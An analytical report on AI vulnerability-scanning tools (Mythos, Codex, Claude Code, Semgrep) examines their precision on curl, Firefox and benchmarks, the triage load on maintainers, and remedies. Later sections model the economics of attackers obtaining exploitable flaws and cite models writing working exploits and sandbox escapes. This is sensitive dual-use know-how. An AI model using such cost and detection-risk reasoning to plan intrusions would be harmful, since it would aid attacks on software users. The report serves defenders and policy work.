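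The maturity of curl's code doesn't fully explain why the Mythos scan found so little. The June, September and October releases brought 51 CVE records for curl, one of which came from the scan. If only half of the other 50 flaws were already in the code that Mythos searched, the scan would have found one vulnerability out of 26, a sensitivity of about 4%. Plenty of vulnerabilities remained in May, and other people found many of them within weeks.

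It is unclear how much of that failure was due to the model. An unnamed person with access to Mythos ran the scan, and Stenberg doesn't know which prompts they used. According to the scan's notes, copies of the model read files in parallel and rechecked each candidate vulnerability against the source code. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had the model test its guesses by executing the software, and their OpenBSD search took a thousand runs.

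Stenberg limited his judgment to "this setup" and added that Mythos might do much better on other code. The later discoveries support that narrow judgment. They don't show what Mythos could have found in curl with more runs and a way to test its guesses. The OSS Scanner results don't show that either, because Anthropic doesn't appear to have said which model the service uses.

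## Comparing results from different codebases

Even the curl results, which come from one program and one team of judges, reflect several causes that changed together. Results from different codebases usually also differ in the types of flaw and the judges. A comparison can isolate the effect of the target only if the tool, the type of flaw and the judge stay the same, and the effect of the tool only if both tools searched the same code.

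### Known flaws and live projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested 11 tools on old versions of projects with 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. It then tested them on the current code of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, where nobody knew how many flaws remained. The table pools the results for two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and for CodeQL, a static analyzer.

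| Tool | Language | Sensitivity, known flaws | Precision, known flaws | Precision, live projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | C/C++ | 60% | 40% | 91% |
| Codex | Java | 64% | 52% | 68% |
| Claude Code | C/C++ | 59% | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Code | Java | 82% | 33% | 18% |
| CodeQL | C/C++ | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| CodeQL | Java | 14% | 10% | 23% |

Codex had a false discovery rate of 9% on the live C and C++ projects and 32% on the live Java projects. The rates were 74% and 82% for Claude Code, and 86% and 77% for CodeQL. The other three static analyzers had rates of 86% to 100%. Five specialized tools built around language models had rates of 79% to 100% when they used GPT-5.4, the model behind Codex.

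Of the 6,442 reports the researchers sampled from live projects, 5,896 (92%) were false. This overall rate is a poor measure of any one tool, because the noisiest tools supplied most of the reports. One of the specialized tools, running on GPT-4, produced 1,870 of the false reports, while Codex produced nine.

Precision should be lower on live code, because every benchmark project was certain to contain a flaw of the type the tools were looking for. Claude Code's Java results fit that expectation, but Codex and CodeQL were more precise on the live projects, probably because the two precision columns use different standards. In the benchmark, the researchers counted a warning in an affected file as false unless it matched the known flaw, even if it pointed to another real one. On the live projects, Codex decided whether each report was real.

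Codex was therefore judging its own work. It accepted 35 of its own 44 findings (80%) and 28 of Claude Code's 131 (21%). The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 94%, but that figure combines verdicts on every tool's findings. In the worst case, the 35 verdicts they disagreed with could all be Codex's approvals of its own findings. That is unlikely, but only a separate agreement rate for those findings could rule it out.

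Codex may also have been more careful. It made 32 tool calls, such as file searches or commands, per reported finding, compared with 21 for Claude Code. The difference between Codex's results in the two languages could be due to chance, since it reported only 22 findings in each and the researchers ran every set-up only once.

### One tool on different code

For some results from the live projects, the tool, the type of flaw and the judge are the same. Claude Code searched the multimedia program gpac and the chat program BitlBee for null-pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an empty memory address. In gpac, 11 of its 15 findings were real, compared with one of eight in BitlBee. CodeQL also did better on gpac, where 24% of its sampled reports were real, compared with 5% in BitlBee, so gpac probably contains more of these flaws.

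Eleven of Claude Code's 14 real findings in C and C++ came from one program, gpac. Without gpac, Claude Code's precision in those languages would have been 8% instead of 26%.

A project's coding style can also affect precision, regardless of how many flaws it has. CodeQL raised 6,345 null-pointer warnings in gpac. In 4,827 of them, the code called a function that never returns null, so the developers had left out the check that CodeQL looks for.

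Semgrep, which sells code-analysis tools, found an even sharper contrast in a test of models that are now obsolete. Its *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python web applications. Semgrep's staff checked all 445 findings by hand. Only 14% of Claude Code's 330 findings and 18% of Codex's 115 were real.

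The test included insecure direct object references (IDORs), flaws that let a user open someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR findings in one application were real, compared with only 3 of 49 in the other ten applications. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the ten real findings may not be independent, because developers who forget a permission check in one place often forget it in similar places.

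### Flaw types and repeated runs

Precision in Semgrep's 2025 test also varied by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR | Open another user's records | 22% (13 of 59) | 0% (0 of 5) |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another user's browser | 16% (12 of 74) | 0% (0 of 28) |
| Path traversal | Reach files outside the permitted folder | 14% (5 of 36) | 47% (8 of 17) |
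| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests for them | 12% (8 of 65) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| Authentication bypass | Get in without logging in properly | 10% (6 of 58) | 14% (5 of 37) |
| SQL injection | Insert commands into database queries | 5% (2 of 38) | 0% (0 of 5) |

Codex had higher overall precision than Claude Code because more of its findings belonged to the types it was good at. If it had reported the six types in the same proportions as Claude Code while keeping its own precision for each type, its overall precision would have matched Claude Code's 14%. Codebases can also differ in their mix of vulnerability types. An application that handles many files might have made Codex look better than Claude Code, and one with many database queries might have made it look worse.

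Semgrep also ran the IDOR search three times on each of three applications, with the same prompt and code. In the application where all ten findings from the main test had been real, the three runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. If the main test had returned only three findings there, all real, Claude Code's IDOR precision across the 11 applications would have been 12% instead of 22%. A difference in results between two codebases can therefore be partly luck, unless the evaluator runs the tool several times on each.

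### Different set-ups on the same code

The software around a model, often called a harness, affects how many vulnerabilities the model finds because it controls which code the model sees, which tools it can use and how its findings are filtered. On the project-scale benchmark, RepoAudit, a specialized tool, found 2 of the 110 known C and C++ vulnerabilities with GPT-5.4, while Codex found 66 with the same model.

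Results also depend on how much information a tool has about the target. Many projects have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and a tool that doesn't recognize them can miss a memory leak. When the researchers supplied a list of those functions and left the code unchanged, Codex's sensitivity on 50 known leaks rose from 68% to 90%, Claude Code's from 80% to 96% and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%. A target can therefore be hard because the tool is unfamiliar with it, even if nobody has searched it thoroughly.

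Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares four set-ups on open-source projects in which the company's researchers had already established which vulnerabilities were present:

| Set-up | Precision | Sensitivity | Cost per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, detailed prompt | 71% | 13% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 69% | 9% | $0.68 |
| Claude Security, using Opus 4.8 | 64% | 12% | $72.55 |
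| Semgrep Multimodal, using Opus 4.8 | 69% | 44% | $0.62 |

Precision was similar in all four, so a reader who saw only precision would miss the largest difference. Semgrep attributes its product's higher sensitivity to how it divides the work. Ordinary program analysis lists every place where the application accepts requests, and the model then examines them one at a time. A model working alone missed up to 90% of these places.

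Semgrep makes Semgrep Multimodal, and it also chose the projects, decided which flaws were real and wrote the prompts for its competitors. It improved those prompts, which roughly doubled the sensitivity of the models working alone and cut its product's advantage from seven or eight times to 3.5 times. Improving them was fair, but the result suggests that a competitor's engineers might narrow the gap further.

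Precision was 14% to 18% in Semgrep's 2025 test and 64% to 71% in its 2026 test. Better models probably explain part of the rise, but the projects and prompts also changed, so the two tests can't show how large that part is.

### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

Two AI searches of Firefox allow a better comparison over time, because they covered versions of the same program released a few months apart and Mozilla, its maker, assessed both sets of findings. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that Firefox 148 fixed 22 vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 and 180 of the 271 as high severity.

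An easier target can't explain this increase. Mozilla had already fixed the 22 vulnerabilities and most of the 90 other bugs from the first search. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that its security team then found dozens more vulnerabilities. These repairs should have made the next search harder, though only slightly. If nearly all of the 271 vulnerabilities were already there during the first search, Opus 4.6 had found at most 22 of 293, or less than 8%.

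Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one Firefox flaw that was 15 years old and another, in the code that transforms XML documents, that was 20 years old. Like many of curl's flaws, both had gone undetected through years of fuzzing, static analysis and security review.

The search had improved, but the new model was only one of the changes:

- **Harness:** Anthropic ran the first search. Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system and tuned it with Opus 4.6 before it received Mythos Preview. Its harness could create and run test cases to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

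- **Scope:** The first search began with the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and grew to nearly 6,000 C++ files, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. Mozilla directed its harness at files it had selected, partly by human judgment. It also searched for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website's code. For those searches, the model could assume that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process.

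- **Budget:** The first search took two weeks. Mozilla's posts don't give the cost or the number of runs for the search with Mythos Preview.

Mozilla attributes its results to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. Its figures for April 2026 come closest to separating the two effects. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Its harness found about 308 of them with Mythos Preview and about 37 with other models. This suggests the model made a large difference, but Mozilla may have given Mythos Preview far more runs, and the other models had already found some of the bugs they were capable of detecting.

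Comparing the two searches by CVE records could have reversed the result, making the second seem to have found much less. Mozilla issued 22 CVE records for the vulnerabilities from the first search. In Firefox 150, it grouped 316 bugs found by its own team, including those from Mythos Preview, under three records.

Mozilla's logs also show a case in which its AI system found nothing because of the target's defenses. Security researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with JavaScript objects that more privileged code relied on, so Mozilla locked those objects. The AI system tried this route many times and failed. Logs of failed attempts are much better evidence that code is sound than an empty list of findings, which could also mean that the tool never tested that code.

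### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft published the results of a pilot called Codename MDASH. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining problems by hand and proposed fixes. They spent about two days on each project on average.

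"Thousands" means at least 2,000 raw findings, so the 99 flaws reported to maintainers were at most 5% of them. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates of real ones, so this percentage doesn't measure the model's precision. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%), so at least that share of the reports was worth acting on. But that figure reflects the whole process, including the human checks, and comparing it with another tool's raw output would credit the model with the researchers' work.

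The six projects also differ greatly. They include ImageMagick, a decades-old image-processing program, and AutoGPT, a much newer tool for building AI agents. It's impossible to tell from the combined total of 99 findings whether the older code yielded fewer.

### The results side by side

The table lists these results alongside those for curl and for Anthropic's open-source program. Empty cells mark details missing from the sources, or figures that would not be comparable.

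| Target | Prior scrutiny | Tool | Budget | Judge | Findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 live projects, C/C++ and Java | Earlier flaws of the same types | Codex | About $5 per project | Codex, with human spot checks | 44 | 80% |
| The same 24 projects | Earlier flaws of the same types | Claude Code | About $10 per project | Codex, with human spot checks | 131 | 21% |
| 11 Python applications, 2025 | | Claude Code | $114 in total | Semgrep | 330 | 14% |
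| The same 11 applications | | Codex | | Semgrep | 115 | 18% |
| Semgrep's 2026 benchmark | | Opus 4.8, detailed prompt | $0.77 per real finding | Semgrep | | 71% |
| The same benchmark | | Semgrep Multimodal | $0.62 per real finding | Semgrep | | 69% |
| Firefox, fixes mostly in version 148 | Decades of fuzzing, analysis and review | Opus 4.6 | Two weeks | Mozilla | 112 | 20% |
| Firefox, fixes in version 150 | The same, plus earlier AI searches | Mythos Preview | | Mozilla | 271 confirmed | |
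| Six projects in the MDASH pilot | | MAI Cyber | About two days of human checking per project | Microsoft | 99 after checking | |
| curl, November 2026 | Fuzzing, outside audits and AI scans | OSS Scanner | | curl's team | 45 | 11% |
| Anthropic's open-source program | Varied | Claude models | | Mostly outside firms | 6,376 reviewed | 94% |

Most of the gap between 11% for curl, 20% for Firefox and 94% for Anthropic's program comes from the definition of a valid finding rather than from the target. The curl and Firefox figures, unlike Anthropic's, count only vulnerabilities. If all three counted every real bug, the figures would be 91%, 100% and 94%. The difference between curl's 11% and Firefox's 20% could come from curl's maturity, its stricter rules or the choice of which findings to report.

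Codex's rise from 18% on the Python applications to 80% on the live projects can't be attributed to the target either. On the live projects, Codex used a newer model, looked for different types of flaws in different languages, and judged its own findings.

The target's effects are clearest within single rows, where one percentage combines results from different programs. Claude Code's 14% combines one application where all ten of its IDOR findings were real with ten other applications where nearly all were false. Its 21% on the live projects depends heavily on gpac. In both cases the tool, the type of flaw and the judge were the same, so the code is the most likely cause of the difference. But neither comparison shows that earlier searching was responsible, because nobody recorded how thoroughly people had already searched each program.

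## Counting what reports cost the people who check them

In three of the four set-ups that Semgrep compared in 2026, a real finding cost less than a dollar. That price excludes the time people spend checking the reports, which can cost far more than the scan. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast Security may have an interest in making cheap scans look expensive, but even at five minutes per finding, checking would cost nearly 70 times as much as the scan.

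### Hours per confirmed vulnerability

The checking cost of a confirmed vulnerability depends on how long a report takes to check and how many reports turn out to be right:

checking cost per confirmed vulnerability = hours per report ÷ precision

If a report takes four hours to check and half of all reports are right, each confirmed vulnerability takes eight hours of checking. At a precision of 10%, it takes 40 hours. Checking time rises steeply when precision is already low. A drop from 50% to 40% adds two hours per confirmed vulnerability, while a drop from 20% to 10% adds 20 hours.

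According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), curl's security team has seven members, and each report occupies three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, and four is a realistic figure. In the bounty's first six years, 15% of reports were real, which at four hours per report implies about 27 hours of work per vulnerability. In early 2026, when only one report in 20 or 30 was real, each vulnerability would have taken 80 to 120 hours.

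These figures cover only the checking. Writing the patch and the advisory takes more time, but that work is spent on real flaws.

### When reports arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a project's maintainers have 20 hours a week for reports, enough to check five. If six arrive every week, the backlog grows by one a week. After a year, 52 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than ten weeks. If ten arrive every week, the backlog after a year is 260 reports and the wait is a full year.

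Delays start before that point because reports arrive irregularly and some take much longer to check than others. The table uses a standard formula for queues with random arrivals and widely varying checking times. If the maintainers use a share *r* of their capacity, the average number of unfinished reports is *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

| Reports per week | Capacity used | Average unfinished reports | Average time until checked |
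|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 4 | 1 week |
| 4.5 | 90% | 9 | 2 weeks |
| 4.75 | 95% | 19 | 4 weeks |
| 5 or more | 100% or more | No limit | No limit |

A 19% increase in reports, from 4 a week to 4.75, quadruples the delay. A team that has coped for years can therefore fall behind quickly.

The formula doesn't include precision. If every report takes four hours to check, the queue is equally long whether the reports are right or wrong. According to *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), AI has made reports almost effortless to submit, and both good and bad reports have increased tenfold. Precision would stay the same, but the workload would rise tenfold, so a team that had used 20% of its capacity would need 200%.

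In May 2026, the curl project was receiving seven or more reports a week. At four hours each, checking them would have taken at least 28 hours a week. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he has said that his six teammates might each have only three hours a week for it, or 18 hours in total. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

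Ellis rejects the idea that triage is easy, repetitive work that only needs more staff, and many projects couldn't pay more staff anyway. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used projects, took in about $2.4 million in 2024.

### Evidence from hospital alarms

Hospitals have long had a similar overload, which causes alarm fatigue. Staff who hear many alarms, most false or unimportant, become slower to react or stop noticing them. In a case the press covered in 2010, a patient died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on duty remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

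In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent on-screen messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm, using blood pressure, other signals and medical records. They found that 88.8% were false, which means a precision of 11%, the same as the share of OSS Scanner findings that curl accepted as vulnerabilities. But the figure applies only to those six types of alarm, and the study didn't measure how the staff responded.

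*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed half of the severe alarms within 11 seconds. For less severe alarms about a patient's condition, the median response time was 132 seconds.

More alarms slowed the staff's responses, especially to less severe alarms. The median response time for severe alarms rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while for less severe ones it rose by one second for every 4.8.

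This suggests that staff under pressure prioritize the most important alarms. The study can't establish that alarm fatigue caused the delays, because busy hours bring more alarms and also leave staff less free time. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell true alarms from false ones. In their interviews, one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Some staff thought colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms, while others thought fatigue delayed the response.

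*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch study of which alarms nurses choose to answer. The researchers placed cameras in the rooms of ten newborns in intensive care, who set off 5,967 critical alarms in about 2,400 hours. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for only 26% of the alarms.

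Many of the alarms ended before anyone could have reached the room. Half of the low-oxygen alarms, the most common type, lasted ten seconds or less. Nurses also received every critical alarm on a handheld device and used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go. They responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones, and were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen. In a questionnaire, they didn't report getting more alarms than they could handle. The low response rate therefore probably reflects judgment as much as fatigue, though the study covered only ten infants in one hospital.

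Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, tested whether removing unimportant alarms helps. They divided 30 nurses and nursing assistants into two groups in a simulated hospital ward. One group faced 18 alarms, eight of which required action. The other faced the same eight but only three of the others. Participants addressed 68.9% of the alarms in the full set and 86.7% in the reduced set.

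The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The group with the full set addressed about 12 of its 18 alarms, and the group with the reduced set addressed about 9.5 of its 11. The first group could therefore have dealt with all eight important alarms, but the published percentages don't separate those from the rest. The drop in mistakes is better evidence of a benefit. Participants mishandled 9.5% of the alarms they addressed with the full set and 2.6% with the reduced set.

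Laboratory experiments have found that people often respond to alarms at about the rate the alarms are correct. If 10% of reports were real, a maintainer who did the same would investigate one report in ten. A maintainer who also couldn't tell which reports were more likely to be real would miss nine out of ten of the real vulnerabilities reported.

Rarity can also make people miss what they are looking for. In experiments where people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they stop looking sooner. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Researchers have found the effect in airport screeners and radiologists, although some experiments with radiologists found little or no difference.

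### How far this applies to written reports

Maintainers are unlikely to miss a vulnerability report the way a nurse might miss a hospital alarm, which lasts seconds and interrupts other work. A report stays in the queue until someone reads it, and the reader can go back over it or ask a colleague. The experiments on rare targets also resemble this work only loosely, because a maintainer with a report already knows where to look. They fit better when someone has to skim hundreds of raw findings from a scan.

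The effect of expectations probably carries over better from alarms to reports. Someone who has just rejected nine reports has reason to doubt the tenth and may give it less time. This could matter more for reports, because a subtle flaw can take hours to understand and a tired maintainer can easily mistake it for a false claim.

The reassuring Swedish result about severe alarms may not apply to vulnerability reports. Hospital monitors assign severity from measured vital signs, whereas a vulnerability report's initial severity rating is the reporter's opinion. Outside reviewers often disagreed with Mythos Preview's ratings. If maintainers can't trust the rating, they have to read most of the report to know whether it is urgent.

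Even a maintainer who never tires or loses patience will build up a backlog if six reports arrive every week and the maintainer has time to check only five.

### Tolerance for false warnings in software

In 2010, the makers of Coverity, a commercial static analyzer, reported that customers tended to ignore the tool once more than 30% of its warnings were wrong. Customers also began to dismiss complicated but correct warnings as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep wrong warnings below 20% for its established checks. Both figures are false discovery rates, although the company called them false-positive rates.

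The first few warnings mattered most, and customers might dismiss the tool if about three in a row were wrong. Customers also tended to call a warning false if they didn't understand it, so the company dropped some checks that found real bugs but were hard to explain. A tool's measured precision can therefore depend on how well it explains its findings as well as on whether they are correct.

The 30% figure comes from a company's experience with its customers, not from an experiment, and it applies to a tool that developers are free to ignore. Maintainers can't ignore vulnerability reports as easily. The curl team kept reading them even when more than 90% were wrong, because any one of them might have described a serious flaw. A project may tolerate far more false reports than Coverity's customers did, but it will spend much more time checking them.

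More recently, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), not vulnerability reports. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop", or 31% in large projects, according to its *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. In all, 59% said the number of contributions had grown since the rise of generative AI.

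In projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had replaced code quality as the maintainers' main concern. Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of these maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Reviewers complained of code that looked clean at first but didn't fit the rest of the project or lacked proper tests.

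The survey's figures are personal estimates from a small sample, and people who feel overworked may have been more likely to respond. But the survey supports the idea that polished work can take longer to judge than obvious rubbish. Three in four maintainers also use AI to help vet contributions (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

### Accurate reports of trivial flaws

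During 2026, much of the work of checking curl's vulnerability reports shifted from invented flaws to real but minor ones. The basic formula understates the effect of this shift because it assumes every report takes the same time to check. Maintainers can reject some invented reports quickly, but Stenberg says better reports take longer, often hours or even days.

Suppose a report of a real problem takes four hours to check and any other report takes one. The table applies these times to the mix of reports in the bounty's first six years and to the mix in the OSS Scanner batch.

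| Per 100 reports | Vulnerabilities | Plain bugs | Neither | Hours of checking | Hours per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty's first six years | 15 | 20 | 65 | 205 | 14 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11 | 80 | 9 | 373 | 34 |

The reports in the second row are much more accurate, but each vulnerability takes more than twice as long to confirm. Removing all nine false reports would save only nine of the 373 hours. By Coverity's standard, a tool with 9% false warnings would be excellent.

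A filter that could recognize plain bugs would save more time. If it moved 60 of the 80 to the project's ordinary bug list, checking would take 133 hours, or 12 hours per vulnerability. The bugs would still be worth fixing, but maintainers could get to them when they had time. They can't safely postpone checking a claimed vulnerability, because it might be serious.

Even a filter that passed only vulnerabilities wouldn't solve the problem if most of them were trivial. A hundred correct reports of low-severity flaws have a precision of 100% and still take 400 hours to check. Hospitals have the same problem with alarms. In the study by Drew and colleagues, 168 alarms correctly detected a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but in 93% of them the rhythm didn't last long enough to need treatment. A better detector of fast rhythms would still have raised those alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend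 adjusting alarm settings to each patient. A scanner could similarly adjust its reports to each project's security rules.

### Remedies

Maintainers can check a report faster if it includes a reproducer (also called a proof of concept). If they normally spend half of the four hours reproducing the problem, a good reproducer could cut the time per report to little more than two hours. At 10% precision, the time per vulnerability would then fall from 40 hours to just over 20. Requiring a reproducer would also stop many invented reports, since nobody can demonstrate a flaw in a function that doesn't exist. But reproducers help little with trivial flaws. Stenberg notes that the 45 OSS Scanner findings came with reproducers, and 36 of the findings were still plain bugs.

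A fix attached to a report saves time after maintainers have confirmed the flaw. Wolf and Cochran argue that maintainers need fixes more than further bug reports. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot can't show how much the proposed fixes helped, because researchers also checked every flaw by hand. Stenberg says that reports to curl rarely include fixes, but that the team can usually fix a problem quickly once it has been confirmed. For curl, a patch would therefore save less time than reliably knowing whether the flaw matters.

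Maintainers also have to check the patch, because a bad one can make a project less secure. One patch from the OSS Scanner batch would have done so. Patches are probably most useful to maintainers who have little time to write code or don't know the affected part well.

Rate limits reduce the number of reports that arrive. If a project receives ten reports a week at 10% precision and has time to check five, a limit of five stops the backlog from growing. If reporters choose what to send at random, the project will receive only half of the reports of real vulnerabilities. If they send their best reports first, the five might include 80% of the real ones. Precision would then be 16%, and the project would spend 25 hours of checking per real vulnerability instead of 40. A limit therefore works best if it makes reporters do some of the checking themselves, but this result is calculated, not measured.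 Reporters could also evade the limit by opening more accounts.

Stenberg submitted the 45 findings to curl's public tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team. Spreading them out didn't reduce the total work, which would still be 180 hours if each finding took four hours to check.

Ending a bounty removes the reward for sending in a guess. When curl ended its bounty, the number of reports dropped only briefly. The change may discourage people who invent flaws for money, but it won't stop those who send accurate reports for credit or to help, especially when finding a flaw takes them almost no effort. It also removes an incentive for skilled researchers, whose reports a project most wants.

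A more radical remedy is for maintainers to stop treating the investigation of vulnerability reports as a duty. Maintainers may ignore ordinary suggestions, but they have traditionally owed security researchers a prompt investigation in return for scarce knowledge and for keeping the flaw secret. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that this exchange no longer makes sense, because maintainers and attackers can now run the same models as the researchers, which makes both the knowledge and the secrecy less valuable. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the programming language Go, thinks the hard part is now deciding which findings are real, and that strangers can't help much with that.

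The argument is strongest for reports that contain little more than a model's output, which maintainers could produce themselves when it suited them. It is weaker for searches that a project can't easily repeat. If curl had ignored outside reports, it would have missed the six vulnerabilities that AISLE found in August. Small projects may also lack the money to run their own scans.

Valsorda makes an exception for reporters whom the maintainers already trust, and other projects have long used trust to manage their workload. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) gives the Linux kernel's "web of trust" as an example. Reading trusted people's reports first should raise the share of valid reports among those that maintainers check. But newcomers may wait a long time for an answer, even when they have found something serious.

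## Judging what a result says about danger

Maintainers have to deal with every report they receive, right or wrong. An attacker running the same scan can discard the wrong findings unnoticed, and may need only one that works. A scan with a precision of 10% can therefore burden a project's maintainers and still be very useful to an attacker.

### What a usable flaw costs

The cost of a usable flaw depends on what each finding costs to produce and check, and on how many findings it takes to get one that an attacker can exploit:

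cost per usable flaw = (search cost + checking cost per finding) ÷ (precision × share of real flaws that are exploitable)

Suppose each finding costs $10 in computing, 10% of findings are real, and one in five real flaws is exploitable. Getting one exploitable flaw then takes 50 findings on average, which cost $500.

| How someone checks a finding | Cost per check | Cost per usable flaw, 10% precision | Cost per usable flaw, 50% precision |
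|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test on a private copy | $1 | $550 | $110 |
| Four hours of a skilled person's time | $300 | $15,500 | $3,100 |

Raising precision from 10% to 50% saves $12,400 per usable flaw when checking is expensive, but only $440 when it is cheap. An attacker who can check flaws automatically therefore has little reason to care about precision.

Checking is easy only for attackers who can run the target themselves. Anyone can download curl, Linux or Firefox, but not a bank's internal payment system. Each failed attempt against the bank's system might alert its defenders. Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed, as they would at 10% precision in this example, and that each failure carries a 5% risk of discovery. The attacker then has a 29% chance of getting in before anyone notices. At 50% precision, 10% of attempts would succeed, and that chance would rise to 69%. Low precision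 therefore offers some protection to systems that attackers can't copy, provided someone is monitoring them.

Defenders can run automatic tests too, which reduces attackers' advantage. But defenders also have to decide whether a flaw matters, write a fix and get users to install it, all of which attackers can skip.

Attackers can also succeed with a tool that has low sensitivity. The Mythos scan of curl may have found only one vulnerability in 26. A tool with an independent 4% chance of finding each of 26 flaws would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Poor precision or sensitivity on mature code is therefore not enough to show that a system poses little danger.

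### Why most flaws never lead to an attack

Many real flaws are useless to an attacker. Some, like the wolfSSL certificate flaw, affect only programs with unusual settings. Others give an attacker little on their own. For example, in tests by the security company Irregular, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

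VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. The share stayed near that level in 2026 even though the number of recorded vulnerabilities more than doubled, which implies that the number exploited roughly doubled too. The true share is probably somewhat higher because some attacks go unnoticed.

That figure describes what attackers have done, but they could exploit far more. OpenAI released its security model GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers in November 2026. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%), according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 known issues in Firefox were more severe than people had thought.

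So whether a flaw is exploitable depends partly on who is trying to exploit it. Wider access to such models could raise the 1.4% share, or it could stay low because attackers already have more flaws than they need.

### The thresholds in company frameworks

Several AI companies have published frameworks that define how capable a model must be before it needs stricter safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

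The table gives the main cybersecurity thresholds, most of them as collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's developers don't yet know about, and "uplift" means help beyond what attackers would otherwise have.

| Framework | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
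| OpenAI, Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them with no person involved, or carry out new attack strategies "against hardened targets" given only a goal |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits |
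| Meta | Find and exploit flaws in popular, well-protected software "that would take human expert teams one month or more" |

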